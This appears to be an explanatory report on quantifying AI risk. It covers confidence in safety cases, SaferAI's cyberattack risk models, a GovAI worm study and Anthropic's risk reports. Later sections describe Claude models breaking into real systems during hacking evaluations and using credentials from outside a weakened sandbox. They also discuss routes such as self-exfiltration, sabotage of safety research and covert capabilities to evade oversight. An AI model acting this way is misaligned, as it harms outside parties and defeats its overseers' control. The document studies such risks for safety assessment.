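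These methods also penalise thoroughness, because every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. A careful case with 200 explicit steps can score worse than a vague one with ten. Assurance 2.0 allows analysts to adjust the result by hand, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare. They suggest instead supporting a claim with several different lines of evidence, so that a single failure would not defeat it.

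A confidence level is also easy to mistake for a risk level. If a company is 95% confident that a model poses no unacceptable risk, the remaining 5% is the chance that this claim lacks adequate support, not the chance of catastrophe. The harm in that case could be large or small. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases can't replace risk models because safety cases don't aim to estimate how likely or severe the harm is.

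Work from 2026 is mixed on how useful these numbers are in practice. Two of the six people who reviewed DeepMind's case tried to calculate how strongly each piece of evidence supported its claim. They found that the exercise forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the resulting numbers were not directly useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* sets a target of 1 in 10,000 for its top-level claim and lists the target's lack of a derivation and a confidence assessment as an open problem.

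The work may be manageable. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that scoring an argument with about 350 parts would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. Diemert and Weber assumed an average of five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence and did not time anyone. Five minutes seems far too short to judge whether a dangerous-capability evaluation brought out a model's full ability.

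### The objection that the numbers are invented

Critics can fairly object that nobody measured Dora's 20%, 95% or 2%. An analyst who wants a reassuring answer could pick inputs that produce one, and the formula would make the result look more scientific than a plain opinion. Some supporters of these methods partly agree. Barrett and colleagues report that the developers of Assurance 2.0 advise caution with absolute probabilities and recommend them mainly for less critical systems, which excludes the cases that matter most here.

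*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that decision-makers have no alternative. The engineers who worried about Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and doing nothing also carries risks. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore a risk until someone measures it, but it doesn't show that a calculation built on rough guesses is better than a single rough guess about the total.

A better defence of the calculation is that it shows what the verdict depends on. Anyone who doubts one of Dora's inputs can change it and see how that affects the verdict.

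| Change to Dora's example | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.11% |
| The argument, if sound, implies 0.001% instead of 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Her credence that the argument is sound is 99% instead of 95% | 0.03% |
| The risk if the argument is unsound is 0.2% instead of 2% | 0.02% |
| The risk if the argument is unsound is 20% instead of 2% | 1.0% |

If a company's limit were 0.5%, it could release the model on every line except the last. Test results ten times more reassuring would hardly change the total, although most of the evaluation budget might go towards getting them. The decision depends on what would happen if the argument failed, and Dora has no measurement of that. A colleague who thinks 20% is more realistic than 2% now knows exactly where the two of them disagree. Neither could have learned this from a report that called the risk "very low".

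## Risk models that turn benchmark scores into probabilities of harm

Dora had to give a single number for the risk if a report's argument failed, and she had no measurement to base it on. A risk model splits such a number into parts, for example how many groups would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would cause. Tests and historical records can supply some of the parts. Experts estimate the rest, so the calculation combines sampled rates with credences.

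SaferAI, a research organisation, made one of the first systematic attempts to turn AI benchmark scores into probabilities of harm. Murray and colleagues describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and a companion study applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

The method has six steps.

1. Define the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, and the analysts keep a small set that is plausible and covers different kinds of attack.
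2. Split each scenario into parameters that experts can estimate.
3. Set a baseline by estimating every parameter for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI model that might bear on a parameter. SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap and testers can rerun them on each new model.
5. Ask experts what value each parameter would take if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score.
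6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For a cyberattack, the parameters in step 2 fit together as

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each stage of an attack. The analysts list the stages, and experts estimate the chance of passing each one, given that the attacker has passed the one before.

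Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 25 attempts, 8% and $220,000, the expected damage rises to about $53 million. No figure rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage is 2.6 times as high. Errors multiply in the same way, so if all four figures are twice what they should be, the total is 16 times what it should be.

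SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is the set of hacking puzzles used in the earlier pilot. BountyBench tests whether a model can detect, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them.

| Input | Measured or judged |
|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios and parameters | Judged, with help from records of past attacks |
| Baseline values | Partly measured, with experts checking them and analysts filling the gaps |
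| Benchmark score | Measured |
| Difficulty of each benchmark task | Measured for Cybench (fastest human time), judged by a language model for BountyBench |
| Value of each parameter at a given score | Judged |
| Which parameters are independent | Judged |

The benchmark score is the only measurement of an AI model in the calculation, and every step from that score to damage relies on judgement. The score is sometimes only loosely related to the scenario. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, so the estimators had to use the model's hacking skill to assess scenarios that start with a fraudulent email.

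The baseline is uncertain because victims often keep attacks quiet and attackers mostly publicise their successes. To see whether expert review would catch bad values, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was a single reviewer, and a planted error is easier to spot than a reasonable-looking figure that is off by a factor of two.

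The question in step 5 also specifies that a model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, which had been unclear to experts in the Cybench pilot. However, the companion study defines the score used in the calculation as the hardest task a model completes in a single attempt. That can be a task the model solves only half the time, and the experts' answers would then describe a more reliable model than the one tested.

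### Multiplying before averaging

Experts disagree, so the analysts have to average their estimates as well as multiply the parameters, and the order can change the result. If two experts each estimate the chance of success at both steps of an attack, the analysts can average the estimates for each step and then multiply the averages, or multiply each expert's estimates and then average the products.

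| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Second expert | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Average | 25.5% | 25.5% | 12.5% |

Multiplying each expert's answers and then averaging the products gives about 12.5%. Averaging the experts' answers for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 25.5% × 25.5%, or about 6.5%.

The second method discards the fact that one expert thinks the whole attack is hard and the other thinks it is fairly easy. It amounts to tossing a coin to decide which expert to believe about step 1, then tossing it again for step 2. Half the time, this pairs one expert's 1% with the other's 50%, a combination neither believes.

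The gap grows with the number of steps. With ten steps and the same two experts, multiplying first gives about 1 in 2,000 and averaging first gives about 1 in 860,000. Averaging first can also give the higher result. If one expert says 1% and 50% for the two steps of an attack, and the other says 50% and 1%, both put the whole attack at 0.5%, but averaging first gives 6.5%.

SaferAI multiplies each expert's estimates together before combining results across experts. Each round of its simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. The results of many rounds form a spread of possible yearly damage. This spread covers only epistemic uncertainty about the average, not variation from year to year.

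Multiplying first seems right when each expert has a coherent picture of the attack, but it requires every expert to answer every question. A study in which email specialists answered questions about one step and malware specialists about the next couldn't multiply first without assuming how the two groups' views are related.

Best guesses cause a separate problem. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which can be far below the average when the range is lopsided. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is

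(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the most likely value is 10 and the limits are 5 and 100, the average is about 24. With three independent parameters like this one, the expected product is 14 times the product of the three most likely values.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this method to build nine models, which cover attackers from amateurs to the most capable states. They wanted human experts to make the estimates, but the work was too much for the experts they could find. They approached 43 experts, and nine accepted.

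The nine experts worked on one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The scenario had ten parameters, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range, a level of confidence and a reason. They followed the IDEA procedure, and superforecasters led the discussion online.

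The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Some answers suggest the task was too demanding. One expert estimated the number of attackers with AI at a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer at all five capability levels.

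The experts' combined estimate of total damage was very skewed. In more than three-quarters of the simulated rounds, the damage was lower than the average, or "expected", damage. A few very high estimates account for much of the headline figure.

### Language models as stand-in experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray, Quarks and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts. They gave it five invented profiles of security specialists. Under each profile, the model worked through the benchmark task, proposed a range, checked it for overconfidence and settled on an estimate. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

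The main check compared human and language model estimates for the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Three of the four terms in the damage formula are quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be about 1/37 as large. In the actual comparison, the human estimate of the rise in total risk was in places more than ten times the model's.

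In SaferAI's other tests, the language model estimated roughly how hard a Cybench task was from its description. It raised its risk estimates for stronger attackers and lowered them for better defences. Its estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, but this is weak support because the two groups in the Cybench pilot differed so much. It also sometimes estimated that attackers would benefit less from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said that this AI could solve all the easier ones.

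*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested panels of language models on Cybench, BountyBench and a third security benchmark. In one comparison, the model panel was closer to a human panel than two human panels were to each other, and it took minutes rather than the months a human panel takes. The paper also checked the model panels against benchmark results, where the right answer is known. This is a better test than agreement with people because human panels can be badly wrong, as the virologists were when they overestimated novices in the laboratory trial.

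Neither kind of check covers the parameters that matter most here, such as how many more groups would attempt an attack. The small spread among the stand-ins is no reason for confidence either, because five profiles of one language model share its training and therefore probably its mistakes. Also, unlike the human experts' uncertainty, theirs did not grow steadily with the imagined AI's ability.

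### What the nine models found

The results compare the baseline with AI as it was in October 2025.

| Attackers | Scenario | Expected yearly damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Fraudulent emails | Higher (largest rise of the nine) |
| Individual professionals | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| Individual professionals | Stealing login details for sale | Higher |
| Criminal groups | Flooding services with traffic | Higher |
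| Criminal groups | Ransomware, small company | Higher |
| Criminal groups | Ransomware, large company | Lower |
| Capable states | Sabotage of a small facility | Higher |
| Capable states | Sabotage of a large facility | Higher |
| Most capable states | Espionage | Lower |

Murray and colleagues also estimated the damage for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The totals were higher still, and the uncertainty was wider in almost every scenario. No single parameter accounted for the increases, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

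The two decreases are odd. The reason given in the stand-in experts' responses was that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But the language model's ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which can lower an average without any real change in risk. The earlier parameter had a most likely value of 10, limits of 5 and 100, and an average of 24. If a stand-in expert's estimate with AI raises the most likely value to 12 but has limits of 8 and 20, the average falls to about 13, so the expected damage nearly halves even though the best guess rose by a fifth.

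Several omissions push the estimates in different directions. The models assume that defenders do not respond and that attackers get around every safeguard. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The models also treat some parameters as independent when they probably aren't. If AI doubled the chance of success, and the better odds drew in twice as many attackers, damage would increase fourfold, but a model that missed the second effect would show only a doubling. The estimates also probably underrepresent rare, enormous losses, because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

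Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and do not present them as forecasts. The comparisons between scenarios may be more useful, but even the direction of a change can depend on how a language model sets its ranges.

### A simpler model for computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti of the research group GovAI, uses a model with far fewer parts and also asks the panel about the outcome directly. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to the next on its own. The study covers worms that wipe, lock or corrupt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, which did an estimated $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

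The panel considered five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they estimated the chance that its members could launch such a worm and the chance that at least one would be willing to. Multiplying the two gives the chance of an attack from that class. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one event, when the events have unequal probabilities, then combines the five classes. Halstead and Righetti multiplied the result by their own estimate of the damage, from $1 billion to $150 billion. The formula treats the classes as independent, but in 2017 a single leak of American government hacking tools supplied both attacks within two months.

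The panel answered under two conditions. In the first, AI would not improve further. In the second, a study would find that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop "elite" exploits in three months of full-time work. Elite exploits need no action from the victim, give the attacker extensive control, and work against more than 10 million systems. The panel also had to assume that the AI model had no safeguards and that anyone could download it.

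In the summer of 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts took part. That winter, 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered a second survey about the model's parameters. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and the respondents never discussed their answers with one another.

In the risk model, the new ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The direct questions in the summer survey produced these medians for 2026.

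| Question | Group | No further AI progress | Elite exploits within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack doing at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti say expected damage rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Answers to the two direct questions agree fairly well on how much AI would multiply the risk, but not on the baseline risk. Halstead and Righetti calculated a baseline of $2.4 billion a year from the experts' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion attack, and about $1 billion from the superforecasters' estimates. When the same groups estimated the damage from all worms, the experts' baseline was six times as high and the superforecasters' was ten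 times as high. Smaller attacks could explain part of the gap, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to do most of the damage, and they call the higher baselines implausible.

Very small probabilities may be the cause. To estimate total damage, respondents assigned probabilities to ranges of loss, and the median superforecaster put 0.1% on losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That 0.1% alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage, as much as the whole increase in the risk model. The 35% on losses between $100 million and $1 billion adds at most $350 million. Such small probabilities may be as unreliable here as in the catastrophe questions, and the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% changes the expected damage by billions of dollars.

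The risk model also revealed disagreements that the totals did not show. Halstead and Righetti's total was similar to those of the median expert and the median superforecaster, but the three differed a lot over which attackers would cause the damage, especially over how willing states would be to release a worm.

Halstead and Righetti treat all the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates because the sample was small and the evidence patchy. The survey also predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had produced two for the same set in several hundred attempts. The median forecasts for when AI would make elite exploits this accessible were around 2030 or later. Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative, and say it is hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable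 as Mythos, without safeguards, would already meet the condition.

The choice of scenario also limits the estimate. The study leaves out worms that rewrite themselves after release, and no adjustment to its five classes of attacker would capture the risk from such worms. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* describes a laboratory prototype of an AI worm that adapts as it spreads.

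### Whether to ask about the outcome directly

Krys defended SaferAI's narrow questions in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A critic there guessed that multiplying many small estimates would give worse results than asking experts directly how much damage an AI model will do, much as the Forecasting Research Institute asked about epidemics.

The critic argued that experts can know much more about a model than its scores on two benchmarks, and doubted that those scores showed much about what Claude Mythos Preview could do in the world. The critic also argued that a fixed multiplication leaves out changes in behaviour. If attacks become very profitable, far more people will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. An expert asked about total damage can take both into account.

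Krys agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the method's main limitation. Some experts had complained that the benchmark task in a question had little to do with the step they were estimating. SaferAI is therefore working on richer indicators, including attacks on simulated networks, analysis of transcripts and records of real incidents.

This answers the complaint about information, but it doesn't favour the risk model, because experts could use the same evidence to answer a direct question. Krys conceded the complaint about structure, that fixed models miss these reactions. Analysts could add links between parameters, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out. He also doubted that people asked for a total would account for the reactions any better.

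Krys pointed out that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic objected that if experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. Krys answered that people asked for a total may be imagining different attacks, in which case their disagreement is partly a misunderstanding. Both problems are real, and a panel that estimated both the parts and the total could show which is larger.

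The risk model has a clearer advantage for deciding what to do. A total of $67 billion doesn't help a company choose which ability to test for or a defender choose which step to block. This advantage is a good reason to build the model, but it doesn't make the model's total more accurate.

Existing research is mixed on whether splitting a question into parts improves estimates. Krys cites three older studies, from a textbook on expert judgement, in which splitting led to better estimates. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that splitting helps in some cases, but also that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse, as they are here.

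A direct test would randomly divide a panel into three groups and give them all the same information about an AI model. One group would estimate the total, another only the parameters, and the third would estimate the parameters and then give its own total. If the third group did best, thinking through the parameters would be useful even though combining them with the formula wasn't. The questions would need answers within a year or so, such as how many ransomware attacks a country's police will record, or how far a team using the model will get in a simulated network. The test would need many such questions, because ransom payments and other costs vary so widely from year to year that one year's results would prove little.

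SaferAI hopes to use both detailed models and direct estimates, and to check the models against the estimates, but it has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Such a check would show where the two methods differ, but not which is right. For common crimes, outcomes could show that within a few years. Data-damaging worms have caused a billion dollars or more of damage only twice since 2009, so the choice of method for them will have to depend on how well each one predicts more ordinary attacks.

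## How developers' risk reports combine the two

SaferAI's models produce a figure for yearly damage. AI companies seldom publish such a figure for the catastrophes they worry about, and their risk reports usually describe the risk in words such as "very low".

### From thresholds to overall judgements

Developers' early safety policies relied on thresholds. A developer described a dangerous ability in advance, tested each new model for it, and promised stricter safeguards for any model that had it. As long as models failed almost every task, the failure rate could be enough to show that a model lacked the ability. Once models began to pass, developers could no longer cite failures as reassurance, but passing didn't prove that a model was dangerous, because a model that does well on stand-in tasks may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon.

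In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed that threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution and without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm.

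A company that writes "we cannot rule it out" expresses a credence without giving its size, which might be 2% or 40%. Acting on a small credence is reasonable when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the possible harm, so the vagueness probably didn't make these two decisions much worse. It matters more for later decisions, because a company can use the same phrase for two models when one is far more likely to be dangerous than the other.

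Anthropic also had to judge whether a model could do the work of Anthropic's researchers, which would speed up AI development. Its tests for this were close to saturation, with models scoring too near the top to separate strong models from stronger ones, so it also asked its staff. In one system card, discussed in a LessWrong thread started by wunan, heavy users reported a median twofold gain in productivity and a mean gain of more than threefold. A mean that far above the median suggests that a few people gave very large answers. Participants in the thread doubted the figures, partly because developers in METR's trial felt faster but were slower.

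In a later survey, Anthropic employees reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists what readers would need to know to interpret this result, including the wording of the question, how long people spent answering, and what the company's leaders believe. Without this information, readers have a precise average but don't know what question the employees were answering.

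In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it committed to writing such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5 "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. The company would apply the stricter standard without settling whether a model had crossed the threshold, and would assess the risk instead. It judged the overall risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".

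That verdict is also subjective. It is about how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe, given its abilities, its tendencies and the company's safeguards, whereas the earlier judgement was about whether a model could do a certain job. The likelihood of a catastrophe is closer to what readers care about, but no test result is enough to establish it.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy extended this approach, with regular risk reports and fewer fixed commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that a policy built on flexibility and a "strong argument" amounts to trusting the company. The objection is fair, though in practice thresholds also depended on that trust. Anthropic rewrote two of them between its February and August 2026 reports, one for automated research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. In a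 later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects any leading company to change a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act on an obvious danger even if its thresholds missed it.

### Five verdicts in thirteen months

Anthropic has published a short series of verdicts on harm from misaligned models. The first is in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and the latest is in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

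| Document | Main models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Sabotage risk report, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| Risk update, 2026 | Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "low" |
| System card, November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | "low" |

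The third verdict shows how coarse the scale is. Anthropic believed that the risk had risen, but not enough to use the next word on the scale, so it added a clause. It could have shown the size of the increase by giving a probability. Anthropic also warned that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

The pilot report gave more detail about its reasons than about the size of the risk. For each way a model might do catastrophic damage, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its values and tendencies, the company's chances of catching it, and anything specific to that case. Some of the evidence was strongly reassuring about long schemes that a model would have to carry out reliably and in secret, but less so about harm from a single act. Test counts would lead one to expect this difference, because a model that slips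 up once in 20 steps will rarely finish a 100-step plan undetected (0.95^100 is about 0.6%) but will usually manage one step.

### The August 2026 report, term by term

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of July 15. The most capable were Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally. The section on misalignment is the most formal and considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code to help later models, or copying itself out of the company's control.

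Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its mitigations would not prevent. For harm that arises by accident of training and follows one of the eight routes, it adds up three kinds of misalignment:

- known misalignment, of a form the company has reason to think exists;
- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would show up across a broad range of inputs;
- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which only narrower conditions would bring out.

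For each kind,

expected harm = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not mitigated

This has the same form as SaferAI's formula for cyberattacks, but Anthropic fills it with words.

| Term | Rating | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Known: probability | High | Observed cases |
| Known: harm if it occurs | Low | Judgement about those cases, and no sign of covert misbehaviour |
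| Known: share not mitigated | Low | Argument that a model would have to try repeatedly and would be caught |
| Unknown pervasive: probability | Very low | None seen in earlier models, training experiments, alignment tests |
| Unknown pervasive: harm if it occurs | None given | |
| Unknown pervasive: share not mitigated | Somewhat low | Judgement |
| Unknown context-dependent: probability and harm together | Low | Experience with earlier models, and judgement that models can't yet complete every step |
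| Unknown context-dependent: share not mitigated | Low | Same argument as for known misalignment |

Only the first rating follows almost directly from observation, because a behaviour that has already occurred has a high probability of occurring, whatever its exact rate. Several of the other ratings rest on Anthropic looking for things and not finding them. The strength of that evidence depends on whether Anthropic would have found them if they existed, just as the strength of the exploit test's zero depended on whether the grader would have recognised a success.

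Anthropic addresses that question in its first claim, which is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. This claim does rest on tests. According to thezvi, models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that if the claim is false, many of its other claims fail too, and that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, which is hard to rule out because these capabilities involve hiding things.

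The rating for unknown pervasive misalignment shows why this dependence matters. Anthropic supports the rating with four lines of argument and gives a separate verdict on each.

| Line of argument | Pervasive misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
| Experiments that deliberately trained misaligned models | somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models went through | somewhat unlikely |
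| The alignment assessment of these models | unlikely |
| All four together | very unlikely |

Several weaker arguments can legitimately support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at even odds, that each "unlikely" divides the odds by four, and that each "somewhat unlikely" divides them by two. Two of each divide the odds by 64, which leaves a probability of about 1.5%. But if all four arguments depend on the assumption that misalignment would have been visible, and that assumption is false, they all fail. Even a milder overlap, in which the other three add nothing to the strongest argument, leaves the probability at 20%.

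thezvi accepts this claim on balance, since pervasive misbehaviour would probably have come to light, but finds several of its supports weak. One concern is that a company which knows what its alignment tests measure will tend, even without meaning to, to train models that do well on them. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment, and that review raised the same concern.

The claim about context-dependent misalignment is weaker, as Anthropic admits. It relies mostly on experience with earlier models, which is likely to miss problems that appear only in narrow conditions. For example, a model that misbehaves only when it has a lot to gain could behave well in millions of ordinary sessions.

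Anthropic relies on two further judgements to cover what the formula leaves out. It argues that its list of eight routes is sufficient, and that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low. On the first, thezvi argues that showing the eight listed dangers are under control is weak evidence about unlisted ones, because the company prepared for those eight. The evidence would be better if someone else had chosen the eight and the company had never planned for them.

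### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's argument still put the covered risk at "very low", but the company rated it "low" because it had become less certain of the argument. It wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating. This is the same adjustment for doubt about an argument that Dora made, but in words instead of numbers. thezvi agrees with the adjustment and adds that the overall rating could not have been lower anyway, because Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately planted misalignment "low" and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

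Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic later described four incidents of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, a Claude model broke into a real system during a hacking evaluation built by an outside partner. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the evaluation to the internet.

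Failure rates calculated from the incidents are not much use for forecasting. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious, which puts the rate for all four at one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, although they describe nearly the same events. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, and all four incidents trace back to one partner's evaluations, so they are closer to one mishap than to four independent ones.

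The large scan is better evidence about undiscovered incidents. It found all four known cases again, which is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of such cases would do that about 6% of the time (0.5^4). This check alone can't rule out that the scan missed as many incidents as it found.

The incidents matter more for the credence than for any rate, because they weaken the assumption that Anthropic would notice if one of its models attacked an outside company. Anthropic noticed the attacks only when it went back to look, after a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that grew out of failures at OpenAI. The August report also appeared before Anthropic had reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets.

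A second discovery had a similar effect on another rating. Anthropic learned that for about eleven months its filters for biological-weapons content had not covered conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the check that followed. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed everything people had written in that period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

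Because staff read all 62, there is no sampling error. The remaining doubt is about what Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but concluded that other unknown problems of this kind were now more likely, and it corrected its February report. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons worsened as well, though it too stayed no higher than "low". In both cases, the count of serious harm was at or near zero, but the credence in harm rose. These are consistent because the company had learned how it could be wrong.

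### Mythos 5.2 and the weakened sandbox

In November 2026, one of the counts in Anthropic's tests fell sharply, but the rating did not change. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results of a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running a model.

| Model | Share of scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Rating of misalignment risk |
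|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Low |

The thirteenfold improvement bears mainly on one term of Anthropic's formula, the probability that known misalignment occurs. It does little to lower that term, because Anthropic already had cases of such misalignment and behaviour that turns up in 3.1% of scenarios still occurs. In 10,000 sessions like those in the test, a model would reach outside its sandbox about 310 times at the 3.1% rate and about 3,900 times at 39%. These counts don't measure how much harm a single case does or how often someone would stop it, and those are the terms that make the product small.

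*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, describes the changes Anthropic made to its August argument. Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, though Anthropic considers them too weak to undermine its first claim. More capable models also weaken the alignment assessment, partly because they may recognise tests, and this weakens the claims about unknown misalignment. Anthropic left five of its eight claims unchanged and described its conclusions as overdetermined, meaning that they would stand even without some of their support.

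So either the better count and the weaker argument roughly offset each other, or neither was large enough to change the one-word rating. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because the rating doesn't show changes within a category.

thezvi fears that describing each model by its difference from the last will let an argument live on after it has stopped being credible. The arithmetic supports the worry. Suppose that a claim starts with a 2% chance of being false, and that each new model raises the odds of this by a fifth. No single step seems to call for a new rating, but after ten models the chance is about 11%. A company could guard against this by rebuilding the argument from nothing every few releases, or by writing down in advance how much cumulative change would raise the rating.

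The same difficulty affects other dangers. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams used the model on difficult scientific projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological and chemical weapons. thezvi agrees, but asks what result would have led to the opposite decision, and asks the same about hacking, where the model solved 341 of 869 tasks on the ExploitGym test.

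Some of the counts in that exercise were counts of opinions. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the virus project said that they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model. The exercise did not test this, so the figure is a summary of the participants' beliefs rather than a measured success rate.

Anthropic is open about the limits of its tests. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's view that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". After its incidents, Anthropic at least temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This was sensible, but it removed some of the conditions in which the worst behaviour had appeared, so a later fall in recorded incidents would be harder to interpret.

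### Automated research: an observed rate and an expected one

In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but rud.is found the company noticeably less confident in that rating than before. Anthropic's best tests built from research tasks had saturated, so they could no longer show that a model lacked the ability being tested. The test on which models could still score higher was CoBench, which measures how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers.

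| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's mark | 85% |

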